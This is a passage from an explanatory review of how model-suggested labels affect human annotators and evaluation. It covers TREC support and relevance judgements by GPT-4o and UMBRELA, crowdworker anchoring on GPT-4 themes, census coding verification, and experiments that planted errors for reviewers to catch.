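The two groups of topics were different, so this gap of 16 percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring. GPT-4o used "partial support", the label that caused the most disagreement, slightly less often on the 14 topics, but that explains little of the gap. If the assessors had agreed with each of GPT-4o's three labels as often as they did when working from scratch, overall agreement on those topics would have been about 57%. The 14 topics may also have been easier in other ways, and with so few, one or two unusual topics could noticeably change the result. Separating the effect of the label from the effect of the topic requires a randomised experiment, like the one with crowdworkers in the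 next section.

When assessors could see GPT-4o's label, the disagreements that fell most were those in which GPT-4o chose "partial support" and the assessor chose "none". Cases where GPT-4o chose "full" and the assessor chose "none" were about as common whether or not assessors saw the label. Thakur and colleagues conclude that assessors who saw the label tended to accept it unless it was obviously wrong. Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would a "partial support" label that made assessors look again and find a supporting phrase they had missed.

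### Re-judging the disagreements

Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disagreements from scratch, about 15 from each topic, to find out whether the assessor or the model was right.

| The independent person | From scratch | GPT-4o's label visible |
|---|---|---|
| Matched GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| Matched the original assessor | 31% | 37% |
| Matched neither | 18% | 11% |
| Kappa with GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.27 |
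| Kappa with the original assessor | −0.03 | 0.07 |

The independent person matched GPT-4o clearly more often than the one third expected by chance, but matched the original assessors at about that rate.

The second column gives a reason not to count every overturn as a model error. If the independent person was always right, the review made the labels worse, because out of every 100 overturns, 37 corrected a mistake, 52 replaced a correct label with a wrong one, and 11 replaced one wrong label with another.

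The independent person wasn't necessarily right, though. They chose "full support" for half of the disputed sentences, while the original assessors had chosen "no support" for 47% of them. GPT-4o had also been more lenient than the assessors, so a lenient third judge would side with it more often even if the assessors' stricter reading was equally defensible. The sample is also fairly small. With about 210 overturned labels, the 95% interval for GPT-4o's 15-point lead is roughly 2 to 28 percentage points, and it could be wider after accounting for the grouping of disagreements by topic, with 15 from each.

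Thakur and colleagues also gave the disputed sentences to another model, Llama 3.1 405B. Its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.60 for the from-scratch topics and 0.46 for the others, while its kappa with the assessors was below zero for both. The agreement between the models doesn't prove that GPT-4o was right, because two models can make the same mistakes.

All these kappas would be higher on an ordinary sample, because the 537 cases leave out every sentence on which GPT-4o and the assessor agreed, including most of the easy ones. On the sentences that remain, anyone who agrees with GPT-4o must disagree with the assessor. A third person who agreed with each side half the time would have a kappa of only 0.25 with each, if chance agreement were one third.

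Leaving out the sentences on which GPT-4o and the assessors agreed has a large effect on the kappas. If the independent person had also judged those sentences, which made up 56% of the from-scratch set, and had agreed with both sides on all of them, that person would have matched GPT-4o on about 78% of the whole set and the assessors on about 70%. With chance agreement of one third, the kappas would be about 0.68 and 0.54, instead of 0.29 and −0.03. These are upper limits, since a third person would sometimes reject a label that both sides had chosen. Nobody re-judged those sentences, so the study can't show how many of GPT-4o's wrong labels the assessors agreed with.

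### Mistakes on both sides

Thakur and colleagues read through some of the disagreements and found recurring mistakes by both GPT-4o and the assessors.

| Who | Mistake | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Treats related terms as the same, such as police and security specialists | Too much support |
| GPT-4o | Misses a claim at the end of the sentence | "Full" when part of the sentence has no support |
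| GPT-4o | Gives credit because the passage is on a similar theme | "Partial" instead of "none" |
| Assessor | Overlooks a fact in the middle or at the end of the passage | "None" instead of "full" |
| Assessor | Seems to rely on memory instead of the passage | "Full" when the passage doesn't contain the fact |

For example, one sentence described Swift's romance with Joe Jonas as age-appropriate because both were 19. The assessor chose "no support", although the cited passage gave both ages and called the relationship "perfectly age-appropriate". Another sentence said that Swift started dating Harry Styles soon after a breakup. The assessor chose "full support", although the cited passage didn't back this up.

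GPT-4o was sometimes too strict as well. It labeled a sentence about partners taking advantage of Swift's naivety as only partially supported, although according to the passage, Swift felt this way about John Mayer.

GPT-4o is an old model, and current models may make far fewer of these mistakes. The assessors' mistakes are more likely to persist, because they come from skimming and from knowing too much about the subject. A survey coder can make the same mistakes by reading only the start of a long reply or by filling in what the respondent probably meant.

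### UMBRELA and the relevance study

The track's organisers ran a companion study on relevance, which is whether a passage answers the search request. They used UMBRELA, which *UMBRELA* (2024) presents as an open-source version of a labelling method developed for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Its prompt asks GPT-4o to consider what the searcher wants, how well the passage matches and how trustworthy it is, and then to give a score:

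- 0, irrelevant: the passage has nothing to do with the request
- 1, related: it is on the subject but doesn't answer the request
- 2, highly relevant: it contains some answer, but the answer is unclear or surrounded by other material
- 3, perfectly relevant: it is devoted to the request and contains the exact answer

The organisers compared four ways of labelling passages:

| Condition | UMBRELA's part | Assessors' part |
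|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Labels every passage | None |
| Manual | None | Label passages as in earlier years |
| Filtered | Removes passages it scores 0 | Label the rest without its scores |
| Post-edited | Removes passages it scores 0 and labels the rest | See its labels and keep or change them |

The coding on NIST's data page, *2024 RAG Search Track*, shows that both mixed conditions left out the passages that UMBRELA had scored 0, so assessors could not correct the score of any that were relevant.

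Assessors tended to lower UMBRELA's labels, for example by moving 182 passages from "perfectly relevant" (3) to "highly relevant" (2). The organisers concluded that people were stricter overall, and that UMBRELA more often drew inferences that people considered unwarranted than the other way round. These 182 one-point changes would not affect the results of a researcher who only needs to know whether a passage answers the request, because both labels would count as relevant.

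The organisers then used each set of labels to rank the competing search systems. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The automatic and manual rankings had a tau of 0.89, so they disagreed on the order of about one pair in 18. Human post-editing didn't bring the rankings any closer to the manual ones, and the organisers saw no obvious benefit for the extra cost.

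The assessors' corrections may still have been correct and useful. A system's score is an average over many passages and topics, so scattered errors largely cancel out, and if the model's labels inflate every system's score equally, the ranking doesn't change. There was also little room for improvement above 0.89, and the manual ranking covered only 27 topics.

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, show how little a ranking can reveal about the labels behind it. They ran UMBRELA's prompt on other models and compared the results with human labels from three earlier TREC collections. These are the figures for the 2023 collection, with GPT-4o's taken from the original UMBRELA study:

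| Model | Kappa with human labels, four levels | Tau with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.06 | 0.87 |

FLAN-T5-large, a very small model, agreed with people on individual passages barely more often than chance, but its labels still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as people's labels did. Errors may similarly cancel out when a survey researcher only wants to know which of several reasons is most common.

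### The dispute over model-made relevance judgements

Researchers were debating model-made labels before TREC 2024. An early experiment with GPT-3.5 produced a tau of 0.86 with a human ranking, but the researchers who ran it warned against replacing people. The main concern in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) is that language models are not people, so their judgements may differ systematically from those of real users. The paper also warns of circularity when the same kind of model both produces the search results and judges them.

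Soboroff, who works at NIST, argues that evaluation and retrieval are the same problem, because both involve predicting which documents are relevant. If a model is the best available judge of relevance, developers should use it as the search engine. If they use its labels to evaluate other systems, none can score higher than the model. When a new system finds a useful document that the model marked irrelevant, the evaluation counts this correct result as a mistake and the system loses points. Soboroff therefore expects later models to look worse than the one that made the labels.

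Human answer keys have the same limit, as Soboroff acknowledges. A second assessor marked against the first would also get less than a perfect score. But a human key sets human judgement as the standard, and human judgement is what search engines are supposed to serve. The objection also applies outside search. If a researcher uses GPT-4o's labels as the reference, a newer model that corrects GPT-4o's mistakes will appear less accurate.

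A 2001 experiment illustrates the danger of judging an answer key by rank correlation alone. Soboroff and two colleagues picked documents at random from those that the competing systems had found, and labelled them relevant. The best systems then looked like the worst. A later analysis explained that random picking favours documents that many systems find, so a system's score measures how much it resembles the others. The best systems scored badly because they found good documents that the others had missed.

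Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, challenge the organisers' conclusions about UMBRELA. They broadly reproduced the high overall correlation, but found that it depended partly on weak systems that any method could place near the bottom. Tau was 0.85 among the best 60 of the 75 systems but only 0.51 among the best 20, where the two rankings disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs of systems.

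The drop matters to anyone trying to show that a new system beats the best existing ones. Some drop was inevitable, though, because systems with similar scores are harder to rank. Clarke and Dietz note that with only 27 topics and no error bars, some of the differences could be noise. They don't report how well two sets of human labels would agree on the top 20 systems, which would show how much of the drop is due to UMBRELA.

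Their evidence of circularity is stronger. A team from Clarke's university built an entry to exploit automatic marking. The team collected the top documents from 15 earlier attempts, had GPT-4o judge them, and put those it rated highest at the top. The entry came 5th when UMBRELA supplied the labels and 28th when people did.

Clarke and Dietz also simulated every team using UMBRELA's labels to reorder its results. The systems improved when scored with human labels, so UMBRELA's labels contained useful information. But UMBRELA's labels could no longer be used to rank the systems reliably. Tau fell from 0.85 to 0.63 for the top 60 systems and to 0.38 for the top ten. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning that seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. Twelve systems had near-perfect scores above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels.

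The simulation is an extreme case, because every system used the labels it was later scored against. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* gives two replies to the charge of circularity. The labelling model may be too expensive for ordinary searches, or it may have information that the search systems lack. The first reply fails if a team can afford to run the model on just its top few results, as the Clarke and Dietz simulation assumes.

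Soboroff accepts that a model trained on people's judgements of the same topics could produce a useful answer key, because it would have information that the competing systems lack. Soboroff also suggests using model labels as rough training data, and using a model to monitor a human assessor's judgements for mistakes. But Soboroff argues that simply asking the assessor "Did you mean 'relevant' instead?" won't work, because people trust computers more than they should.

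Supporters of model labels also point out that the people who would otherwise do the labelling are often worse at it than trained NIST assessors, and argue that the model should be compared with those people. Soboroff quotes the Bing team's report that its model's labels were more accurate than those of any outside labeller, and far cheaper.

Soboroff is less sceptical about using models to judge support. He co-authored *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the support study, which suggests that models can be a reliable alternative to human assessors for that task. This is compatible with his scepticism about relevance judgments, because an assessor of support has the passage as evidence, whereas relevance depends on what a searcher wants.

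### Later results from TREC

The 2025 track used longer requests, which the organisers split into subtopics. Assessors scored each passage from 0 to 4 according to how many subtopics it covered. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares these scores with 36 sets of automatic labels. The best set, from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, matched the assessors on 34% of passages, with a kappa of 0.21. A version that used GPT-5 matched on 29%. According to NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025), another set used a majority vote among several variants of UMBRELA. That set matched on 27%.

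The low figures may partly reflect different instructions. The organisers prompted models to lower the score of a passage that contained irrelevant material, but the published description of the assessors' scale has no such rule. Percent agreement is a poor guide here. One set of labels matched the assessors on 32% of passages, nearly as many as the best set, but had a kappa of 0.01.

Even so, when Upadhyay and colleagues combined several models' labels to rank the search systems, the order was close to the one based on human labels. Similarly, for support, GPT-OSS 120B scored nearly every system higher than the assessors did but ranked them in much the same order. Some systems gained more than others, and one that used GPT-5 rose from 0.41 to 0.68 and from 28th place to 16th.

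Human work did help with one measure in 2025, the share of essential facts that each answer contained. The ranking was furthest from the fully manual one when models did everything, closer when people supplied the relevance labels, and closest when people also edited the list of facts and GPT-4.1 only checked which facts each answer included. On a broader measure, the number of subtopics covered, editing the list did not improve the ranking in this way.

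Models also tend to choose higher relevance labels than people in *NormasTCU* (2026), a test collection in Brazilian Portuguese with four human annotators. On the 437 pairs of requests and documents where all four people agreed, the best model, DeepSeek 3.2, chose the same label about 75% of the time. Most of those matches were on irrelevant documents. Disagreement among the annotators can't explain the remaining 25%.

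Another 2025 task divided the work between NIST and GPT-5. Its organisers wanted to find out which language models could answer which questions, and had planned for NIST assessors to label the answers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) reports that NIST instead supplied correct answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 compared every model's answer with them. This gave GPT-5 information that the models being tested didn't have, which partly meets Soboroff's objection. It also changed the labelling task from judging expertise to matching answers.

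In 2026, TREC began testing model judges in TREC Auto-Judge. Participants receive the systems' output and submit scores from their own model judges for comparison with human labels. The organisers, who include Dietz, want to learn where such judges fail and which safeguards help. The deadline for entries was 14 October 2026.

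## Crowdworkers reviewing suggested themes

At TREC, the assessors saw GPT-4o's labels on some topics but not on others, so differences between the topics could explain part of the result. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara avoided this problem by having separate groups of crowdworkers label the same quotations, some with a model's suggestions and some without. One of their preregistered hypotheses, that suggestions would save time, turned out to be wrong.

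### The quotations and the suggestions

The quotations came from small-group conversations in two American cities. New York residents talked in 2022 about the pandemic and how they decided whether to get vaccinated. Boston residents talked in 2021 about life in the city before a mayoral election. Community partners had written a codebook for each set of conversations, with 20 themes for New York and 41 for Boston. The researchers took 200 quotations from each city, averaging 592 characters, and five crowdworkers labelled each one by ticking every theme that applied.

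The New York quotations went to four groups of workers:

- a control group, which saw no suggestions
- a group that saw a list of GPT-4's themes under the quotation, headed "Suggested tags"
- a group that saw the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- a group that saw GPT-4's themes already highlighted among the answer boxes

Another group saw text suggestions for New York from a different model, Llama 3.1 70B. Boston had a control group and a group that saw text suggestions from GPT-4.

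The preprint reports 410 annotators, but the abstract of the published version gives 350. The lower figure fits the design, since seven groups with 200 quotations per group and five workers per quotation make 7,000 annotations, enough for 350 people to annotate 20 quotations each. Neither version explains the difference, but the preprint's figure may include workers who dropped out partway, since the team reassigned some tasks, or some of the 35 people who took part in a preliminary trial.

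### Majority votes and overlap

To combine the five workers' answers, Schroeder and colleagues gave a quotation a theme if at least three of them had ticked it. They then measured how many of the model's themes the crowd had also chosen:

overlap = |A ∩ H| / |A|

Here A is the set of themes the model gave a quotation, H is the set the crowd gave it, and the bars mean the number of themes in a set. If GPT-4 suggests four themes and the majority accepts three and adds two others, the overlap is 3/4, because additions don't affect it. The final figure is the average overlap across all quotations to which the model gave at least one theme.

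The researchers repeated the calculation with stricter rules, requiring four or all five workers to choose a theme. These are the results for New York, with a range covering the three ways of showing GPT-4's suggestions:

| Votes needed | No suggestions | Suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

When crowdworkers saw no suggestions, the majority left out 60% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. When they could see those themes, the majority rejected only 13–19%. Unanimous agreement was highest with highlighting, at 38%. Overlap with Llama's suggestions was lower under the majority rule, at 65%.

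A majority vote can make a change in individual behaviour look larger than it is. If five workers choose independently, raising each worker's chance of choosing a theme from 45% to 70% raises the chance that a majority chooses it from 41% to 84%. The figures in the table imply that, on average, a worker chose between 30% and 54% of GPT-4's themes without seeing them and between 65% and 78% after seeing them. The average rise for an individual could therefore be anywhere from about 11 to 48 percentage points.

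### Confidence without speed

The suggestions didn't save the workers any time. In New York, workers spent an average of 54 seconds on a quotation without suggestions, 66 with highlighted suggestions from GPT-4 and about 78 with text suggestions. In Boston, the average rose from 72 seconds without suggestions to 84 with them. The groups with suggestions also had to say how helpful the suggestions were for each quotation, which may account for some or all of the extra time.

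In New York, workers who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task and the community better. The Boston results were similar on three of the four questions. Workers rated the suggestions an average of 1.24 on a scale from 0 (not helpful or accurate) to 2 (helpful and accurate overall).

The researchers included questions with clear answers to check that workers understood the task. Workers failed 11.6% of these, with no significant difference between groups. But nearly everyone in the preliminary trial had agreed on these questions, so the results can't show whether workers relied too much on suggestions when the answer was unclear.

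### A higher score for the same labels

Schroeder and colleagues next calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, treating the crowd's labels as correct. Averaged over the 20 New York themes, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama's score likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

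The theme "Basing decisions on data", for example, applies when speakers say they considered research or evidence before deciding about the vaccine.

| | Workers without suggestions | Workers with text suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations given the theme by GPT-4 | 18 | 18 |
| Quotations given the theme by the crowd | 4 | 19 |
| Quotations given the theme by both | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-4's precision | 22% | 83% |
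| GPT-4's recall | 100% | 79% |
| GPT-4's F1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

The paper reports the crowd's totals and the F1 scores, and the other numbers can be calculated from these. It lists GPT-4 as using the theme only 12 times, but that would limit the second F1 score to 0.77, and the reported score is higher. A total of 18 fits both scores and matches the total the paper's figures imply for Llama, so the two models' totals were probably swapped.

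The change would also affect an analyst who never scores a model. In the control group's labels, the speakers' most common personal motives were avoiding the virus (21 quotations) and getting back to normal (16), and very few speakers mentioned data. In the labels from workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions, data tied with getting back to normal for second place. A health department planning a vaccination campaign might draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels, even though people reviewed every quotation in both.

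The size of the increase varied by theme. GPT-4's F1 score for health education by community organisations rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score for discussion of a post-pandemic future stayed at 0.81.

Reviewed labels can also distort comparisons between models. In their study of grammatical labels, Berzak and colleagues scored two taggers against three references for the same sentences:

| Reference labels | Turbo tagger | Stanford tagger |
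|---|---|---|
| Made by people from scratch | 95.32% | 95.59% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 97.62% | 96.64% |
| Corrected Stanford output | 96.43% | 97.76% |

The taggers were about equally accurate against the human-made labels, but each scored about a point higher than the other when its own corrected output was the reference. Both also scored higher against the other tagger's corrected output than against the human-made labels, because they shared some choices that people working alone wouldn't have made. A reference built by having people review GPT-4's labels will probably give GPT-4 an advantage over its competitors, and may raise their scores too.

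### Anchoring, learning or correcting omissions

The experiment shows that suggestions change people's labels, but not whether the new labels are worse, because nobody independently decided which themes were correct. The workers may have anchored on the suggestions, learned from them how to use the codebook, or noticed themes they would otherwise have missed. In the experiments in the next section, researchers planted known errors, so they could tell directly whether reviewers accepted wrong labels.

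In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman showed that even an uninformative number can pull people's estimates towards it, an effect known as anchoring. A suggested theme can have a similar effect because a reviewer may only check whether it is acceptable, instead of looking for the best answer. With a flexible codebook, many themes are acceptable. In one example from the New York codebook, a speaker had information from a doctor but didn't trust it to be up to date. A worker without suggestions might tick the themes for health care providers and mistrust of the vaccine. If a list of suggestions also included "Basing decisions on data", the worker could reasonably accept it, since the speaker did consider the information.

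Workers saw the same suggestions in all three formats, yet unanimous agreement varied from 28% to 38%. This points to anchoring, because the format shouldn't have mattered if people had judged each suggestion purely on its merits. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the researchers tested the highlighted format only against the control group, not against the other two formats.

The grammar study provides stronger evidence. Berzak and colleagues looked at labels from the Turbo tagger that a student had approved but that differed from the human-made ones. An independent judge preferred the human-made label in 85% of the 48 cases where the Stanford tagger had disagreed with Turbo, but in only 52% of the 243 cases where the two taggers had agreed. So the students had approved Turbo mistakes that people working from scratch would often have avoided, but the labels both taggers chose were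 about as good as the human-made ones.

Learning is harder to test with this design, because no worker had to continue without suggestions after seeing some. If people had learned a broader use of a theme, they should also have applied it to quotations for which GPT-4 hadn't suggested it. In the table above, the crowd applied "Basing decisions on data" to four such quotations, compared with none in the control group. That is consistent with a little learning, but most of the increase came from accepting GPT-4's suggestions.

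An older experiment gives some evidence that people don't trust suggestions more as they work. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), students accepted about 70% of the suggested labels, and this share hardly changed between two rounds. They corrected many wrong suggestions, and the groups given suggestions were more accurate than the group without them.

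The unaided workers probably missed some themes. They had to consider 20 boxes for each quotation, and the majority rule dropped any theme that only two of the five noticed. Even trained people overlook labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their writers or speakers, an expert reviewed cases where a model and the original annotators had disagreed. In one case, the model had correctly recognised a vegetarian from "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!"), and the annotators had not.

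GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other more than with the unaided crowd. Llama's average F1 was 0.62 when measured against GPT-4's labels. This could mean that both models found themes people had missed, or that they applied the codebook too broadly in similar ways. The prompt asked for a "comprehensive" set of labels, which may have encouraged the models to assign too many, a problem Soria found in survey coding.

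Sometimes the codebook was at fault. One theme about community organisations is called "Reducing barriers", but its definition covers any mention of a barrier to carrying out a health decision, so someone who goes by the name will use it less often than someone who goes by the definition. GPT-4 received all the definitions in its prompt. Workers had to spend at least three minutes reading the codebook, but the labelling page showed only the names unless they opened a definition. The control group gave the theme to only six quotations, and GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.32 to 0.78 when workers saw its suggestions. Some of them may have checked the definition after an unexpected suggestion and sensibly corrected their labels.

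### When an expert judges both sides

Finding out whether people or models miss more requires a judge who doesn't know whose labels are whose. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) made this blind comparison using 2,560 messages that American schoolteachers and other educators had sent to an AI system. Three trained people and five models separately applied a codebook with 72 codes. Another education researcher then compared pairs of code sets for the same message and chose the better one.

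The models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. Jaccard similarity, the number of codes that two coders both chose divided by the number that either chose, averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. But when the expert had a preference, it was for the human's coding in 51.5% of cases and the model's in 48.5%, a difference well within chance.

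The newer models generally did better. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coder in 58.8% of comparisons, although the 95% interval (49% to 69%) includes an even split. The expert preferred GPT-4o to the human coder in only 39.8%. The near-tie overall therefore depends on which models Liu and colleagues included.

The results for individual codes suggest that people miss some themes while models overuse others. These are the shares of disputed uses that the expert approved:

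| Code | When a person used it | When a model used it |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry and deep questions | 23% | 65% |
| English language arts skills | 30% | 61% |
| Summative (end-of-unit) assessments | 75% | 21% |
| Tiered scaffolding (support at several levels) | 86% | 27% |

A reviewer who accepted every suggestion would probably improve the first two codes and worsen the last two. The percentages are rough, because half the codes had 18 or fewer disputed comparisons, and another expert might have sided with the human coders more often. The coders didn't see the models' labels, so the study can't measure anchoring. The study also shows that agreement among people doesn't reliably mean they are correct. On English language arts skills, the human coders agreed with one another fairly well (0.48), but the expert thought they used the code too narrowly.

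For the New York quotations, the most likely explanation is a mixture of anchoring and corrected omissions, but nobody can calculate the proportions without such a blind comparison. The rise in GPT-4's F1 is misleading in either case. Workers who anchored copied GPT-4's mistakes into the reference. If workers corrected omissions, the control group's labels had made GPT-4 look worse than it was, but scoring it against the reviewed labels would still not catch any mistakes the workers missed.

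### Experts and later replications

Crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence. They had no connection to the communities, they were new to the codebook, and their agreement in the preliminary trial was low to moderate. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists might be more willing to reject suggestions. Berzak and colleagues note that earlier psychological experiments found anchoring in experts too, but less of it.

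Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, tested six education analysts on school improvement plans written by head teachers. The study followed up an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2024). Analysts in that experiment worked faster with a model's list of suggested topics, but they anchored on it and produced different lists depending on whether they had seen it.

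In the first stage of the new study, pairs of analysts listed the topics they found in 11 plans. The pair without suggestions listed 15 topics. A pair that had seen the model's eight topics listed eight, and a pair that had also been warned about anchoring listed 11. Seven of that pair's 11 topics matched the model's, more than in either of the other lists, so the warning didn't make the pair more independent. But each group had only two people, so personal habits could explain the differences.

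In the second stage, all six analysts applied an agreed list of 13 topics to new plans, working under each condition in turn:

| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.64% | 73.44% | 71.41% |
| Kappa between analysts | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Suggestions raised agreement with the model by 19 percentage points, close to the 16-point difference among TREC's trained assessors. Both are much smaller than the rise of over 40 points in the crowdworkers' majority votes, but within the possible range for individual crowdworkers. The three studies show that expertise doesn't remove the effect, but their measures and tasks are too different to show whether experts resist suggestions better.

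Akter and colleagues found no significant change in how often the analysts used any topic. But the study covered only 12 plans in this stage, so a shift large enough to alter a report's conclusions could easily have gone undetected. For academic assessments, which analysts working alone found in about 20% of passages, the estimated change was one percentage point, with a 95% interval from roughly 12 points down to 14 points up.

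In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026), annotators labelled online comments about the housing market, first on their own and later by correcting a model's labels. In the second round, they agreed with one another much more and used the labels in different proportions. The model's own labels showed no similar shift between rounds, so differences between the two sets of comments probably don't explain the change. Practice could still explain some of the extra agreement, because everyone worked without suggestions first.

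Other tasks have produced smaller effects. Langner and colleagues saw agreement fall only slightly when they hid a model's emotion labels from two annotators. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* reports a pilot study in which 18 people marked when events in ambiguous videos started and ended and whether the events were normal. Suggestions from an image-recognition program cut the average time by 23% and made the annotators more consistent. Their labels stayed about as close to a human consensus as before.

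## Reviewers faced with planted errors

Researchers can measure undercorrection, the share of wrong labels that a reviewer leaves unchanged, only if they know which labels are wrong. They can have experts label the same items separately, or they can plant the errors themselves. Statistical offices used experts this way in the 1960s, when clerks did the first pass and other clerks checked their work.

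### One clerk checks another

At Statistics Sweden, clerks turned census answers about jobs and households into numerical codes. Lyberg (1986), in *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden*, describes two ways of checking these codes. In dependent verification, or visible-label review, the verifier sees the code already assigned. In independent verification, several clerks code the same form without seeing each other's codes, and a rule such as a majority vote picks the final one. The office's rule of thumb was that dependent verifiers leave half of the wrong codes unchanged.

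A 1967 study tested dependent verification on forms from the 1965 census. Three especially skilled coders worked independently, and the code that most of them chose counted as correct. These are the results for an easy variable and a hard one in one of the study's four samples:

| | Relationship to head of household | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Codes compared | 1,147 | 548 |
| Wrong before verification | 19 (1.7%) | 80 (14.6%) |
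| Wrong after verification | 9 | 53 |
| Reduction in errors | 53% | 34% |

The reduction may understate the share of errors that the verifiers caught, because some of the codes that were wrong afterwards may have been correct until the verifiers changed them. The verifiers therefore left at most 47% of the errors in the household codes uncorrected, and at most 66% of those in the industry codes. Lyberg adds that the figures probably make the verifiers look worse than they were, because the skilled coders disagreed among themselves on 14% of the industry codes, and a clerk who sided with the minority was counted as wrong.

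By 1986 Statistics Sweden had largely switched to independent verification, although it was slower and more expensive. This method also produced some errors. In 1977 tests, an expert rejected 0.7% to 1.8% of the occupation codes that a majority had chosen.

Lyberg also considered who should code and who should check. Suppose one group of clerks gets 20% of codes wrong, another gets 10% wrong, and both miss half the errors when they check. If the better clerks check the other group's work, 10% of the final codes are wrong. If they code and the other group checks, 5% are wrong. Managers resisted having the better clerks code. The same arithmetic supports giving a model the first pass when it is more accurate than the people available, as long as those people still catch a reasonable share of its errors.

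### Why checkers let errors through

*Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) confirmed the old rule of thumb, reporting that control coders missed at least 50% of errors. People who checked lists of housing units did better, adding 81% of the missing units. A missing housing unit may be easier to recognise than a wrong occupation code, which is often a matter of judgement.

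Lyberg and colleagues proposed four principles to explain why checkers miss errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, apply them to people who review AI suggestions:

- People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a label without examining it properly.
- People rely on shortcuts, such as a first impression of how good the labels are.
- Liking or trusting the source of a label can override reasoning about the label itself.
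- People expect a system to be logical. A reviewer who sees "pet" beside "my dog's ashes" may assume that there was a reason for it.

Beck and colleagues designed an experiment around the first three principles. They left out the fourth because they could not observe what reviewers expected of the system.

### Errors that follow the program

Before language models, researchers often had a simpler program label the text and asked people to correct the labels, a method called pre-annotation. Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, had two annotators label the part of speech of every word in 50 English newspaper sentences and later correct automatic labels for the same sentences. Half the sentences had labels from a strong tagger, which was 96.4% accurate on a larger set of sentences, and half from a weak one, which was 81.6% accurate.

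| | Accuracy from scratch | Accuracy when correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, strong tagger | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Annotator 1, weak tagger | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Annotator 2, strong tagger | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Annotator 2, weak tagger | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved with both taggers, although some of the improvement may have come from practice, since both annotators had seen the sentences before. The more accurate annotator got worse with the weak tagger, making mistakes that Fort and Sagot considered so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them. Both annotators said they had concentrated harder when working from scratch.

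The kind of mistake also changed. Annotator 1's errors were more random without suggestions. When correcting the strong tagger, this annotator repeatedly labelled past participles as adjectives, a recurring error in the tagger's output. This mistake occurred only four times, so the evidence is weak, but such a pattern would matter in a survey because errors in the same direction don't cancel out in the totals.

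Reviewers can also overlook what a program has left out. Fort and Sagot cite an earlier study in which annotators tended not to notice names that the program hadn't marked. AI reviewers have a similar weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested them on clinical notes with planted errors. One judge scored 0.89 at telling a note with false content from a clean version, but no more than 0.56 when the error was a missing fact. Guessing would score 0.5.

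### Ten emissions tables

Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure for a particular year and type of emissions. The figure was described as coming from an AI, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had written all the figures themselves so they could control which were wrong and how.

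The study randomly varied three things, which made eight groups (a 2×2×2 design):

- Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to reject it.
- The figures for the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the other seven tables counted towards the results. Four had a wrong figure and three had a correct one. Experts had already established the right answers, and the planted errors resembled mistakes that language models had made on the same kind of table.

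| Planted error | Share of reviewers who caught it |
|---|---|
| A wrong digit | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or type of emissions | About 77% |
| A figure that breaks one of the task's rules | 31% |

Reviewers can catch the first two kinds of error just by comparing the figure with the table. To catch the third, they need to understand the rules, which cover matters such as whether a figure applies to the whole company. These rules were at the bottom of every screen, but more than two-thirds of reviewers accepted the wrong figure.

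Reviewers also rejected correct figures that they didn't understand. Companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity using either their supply contracts or the average for the local grid. Only 21% of reviewers accepted a correct figure for BlackBerry that depended on this distinction, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

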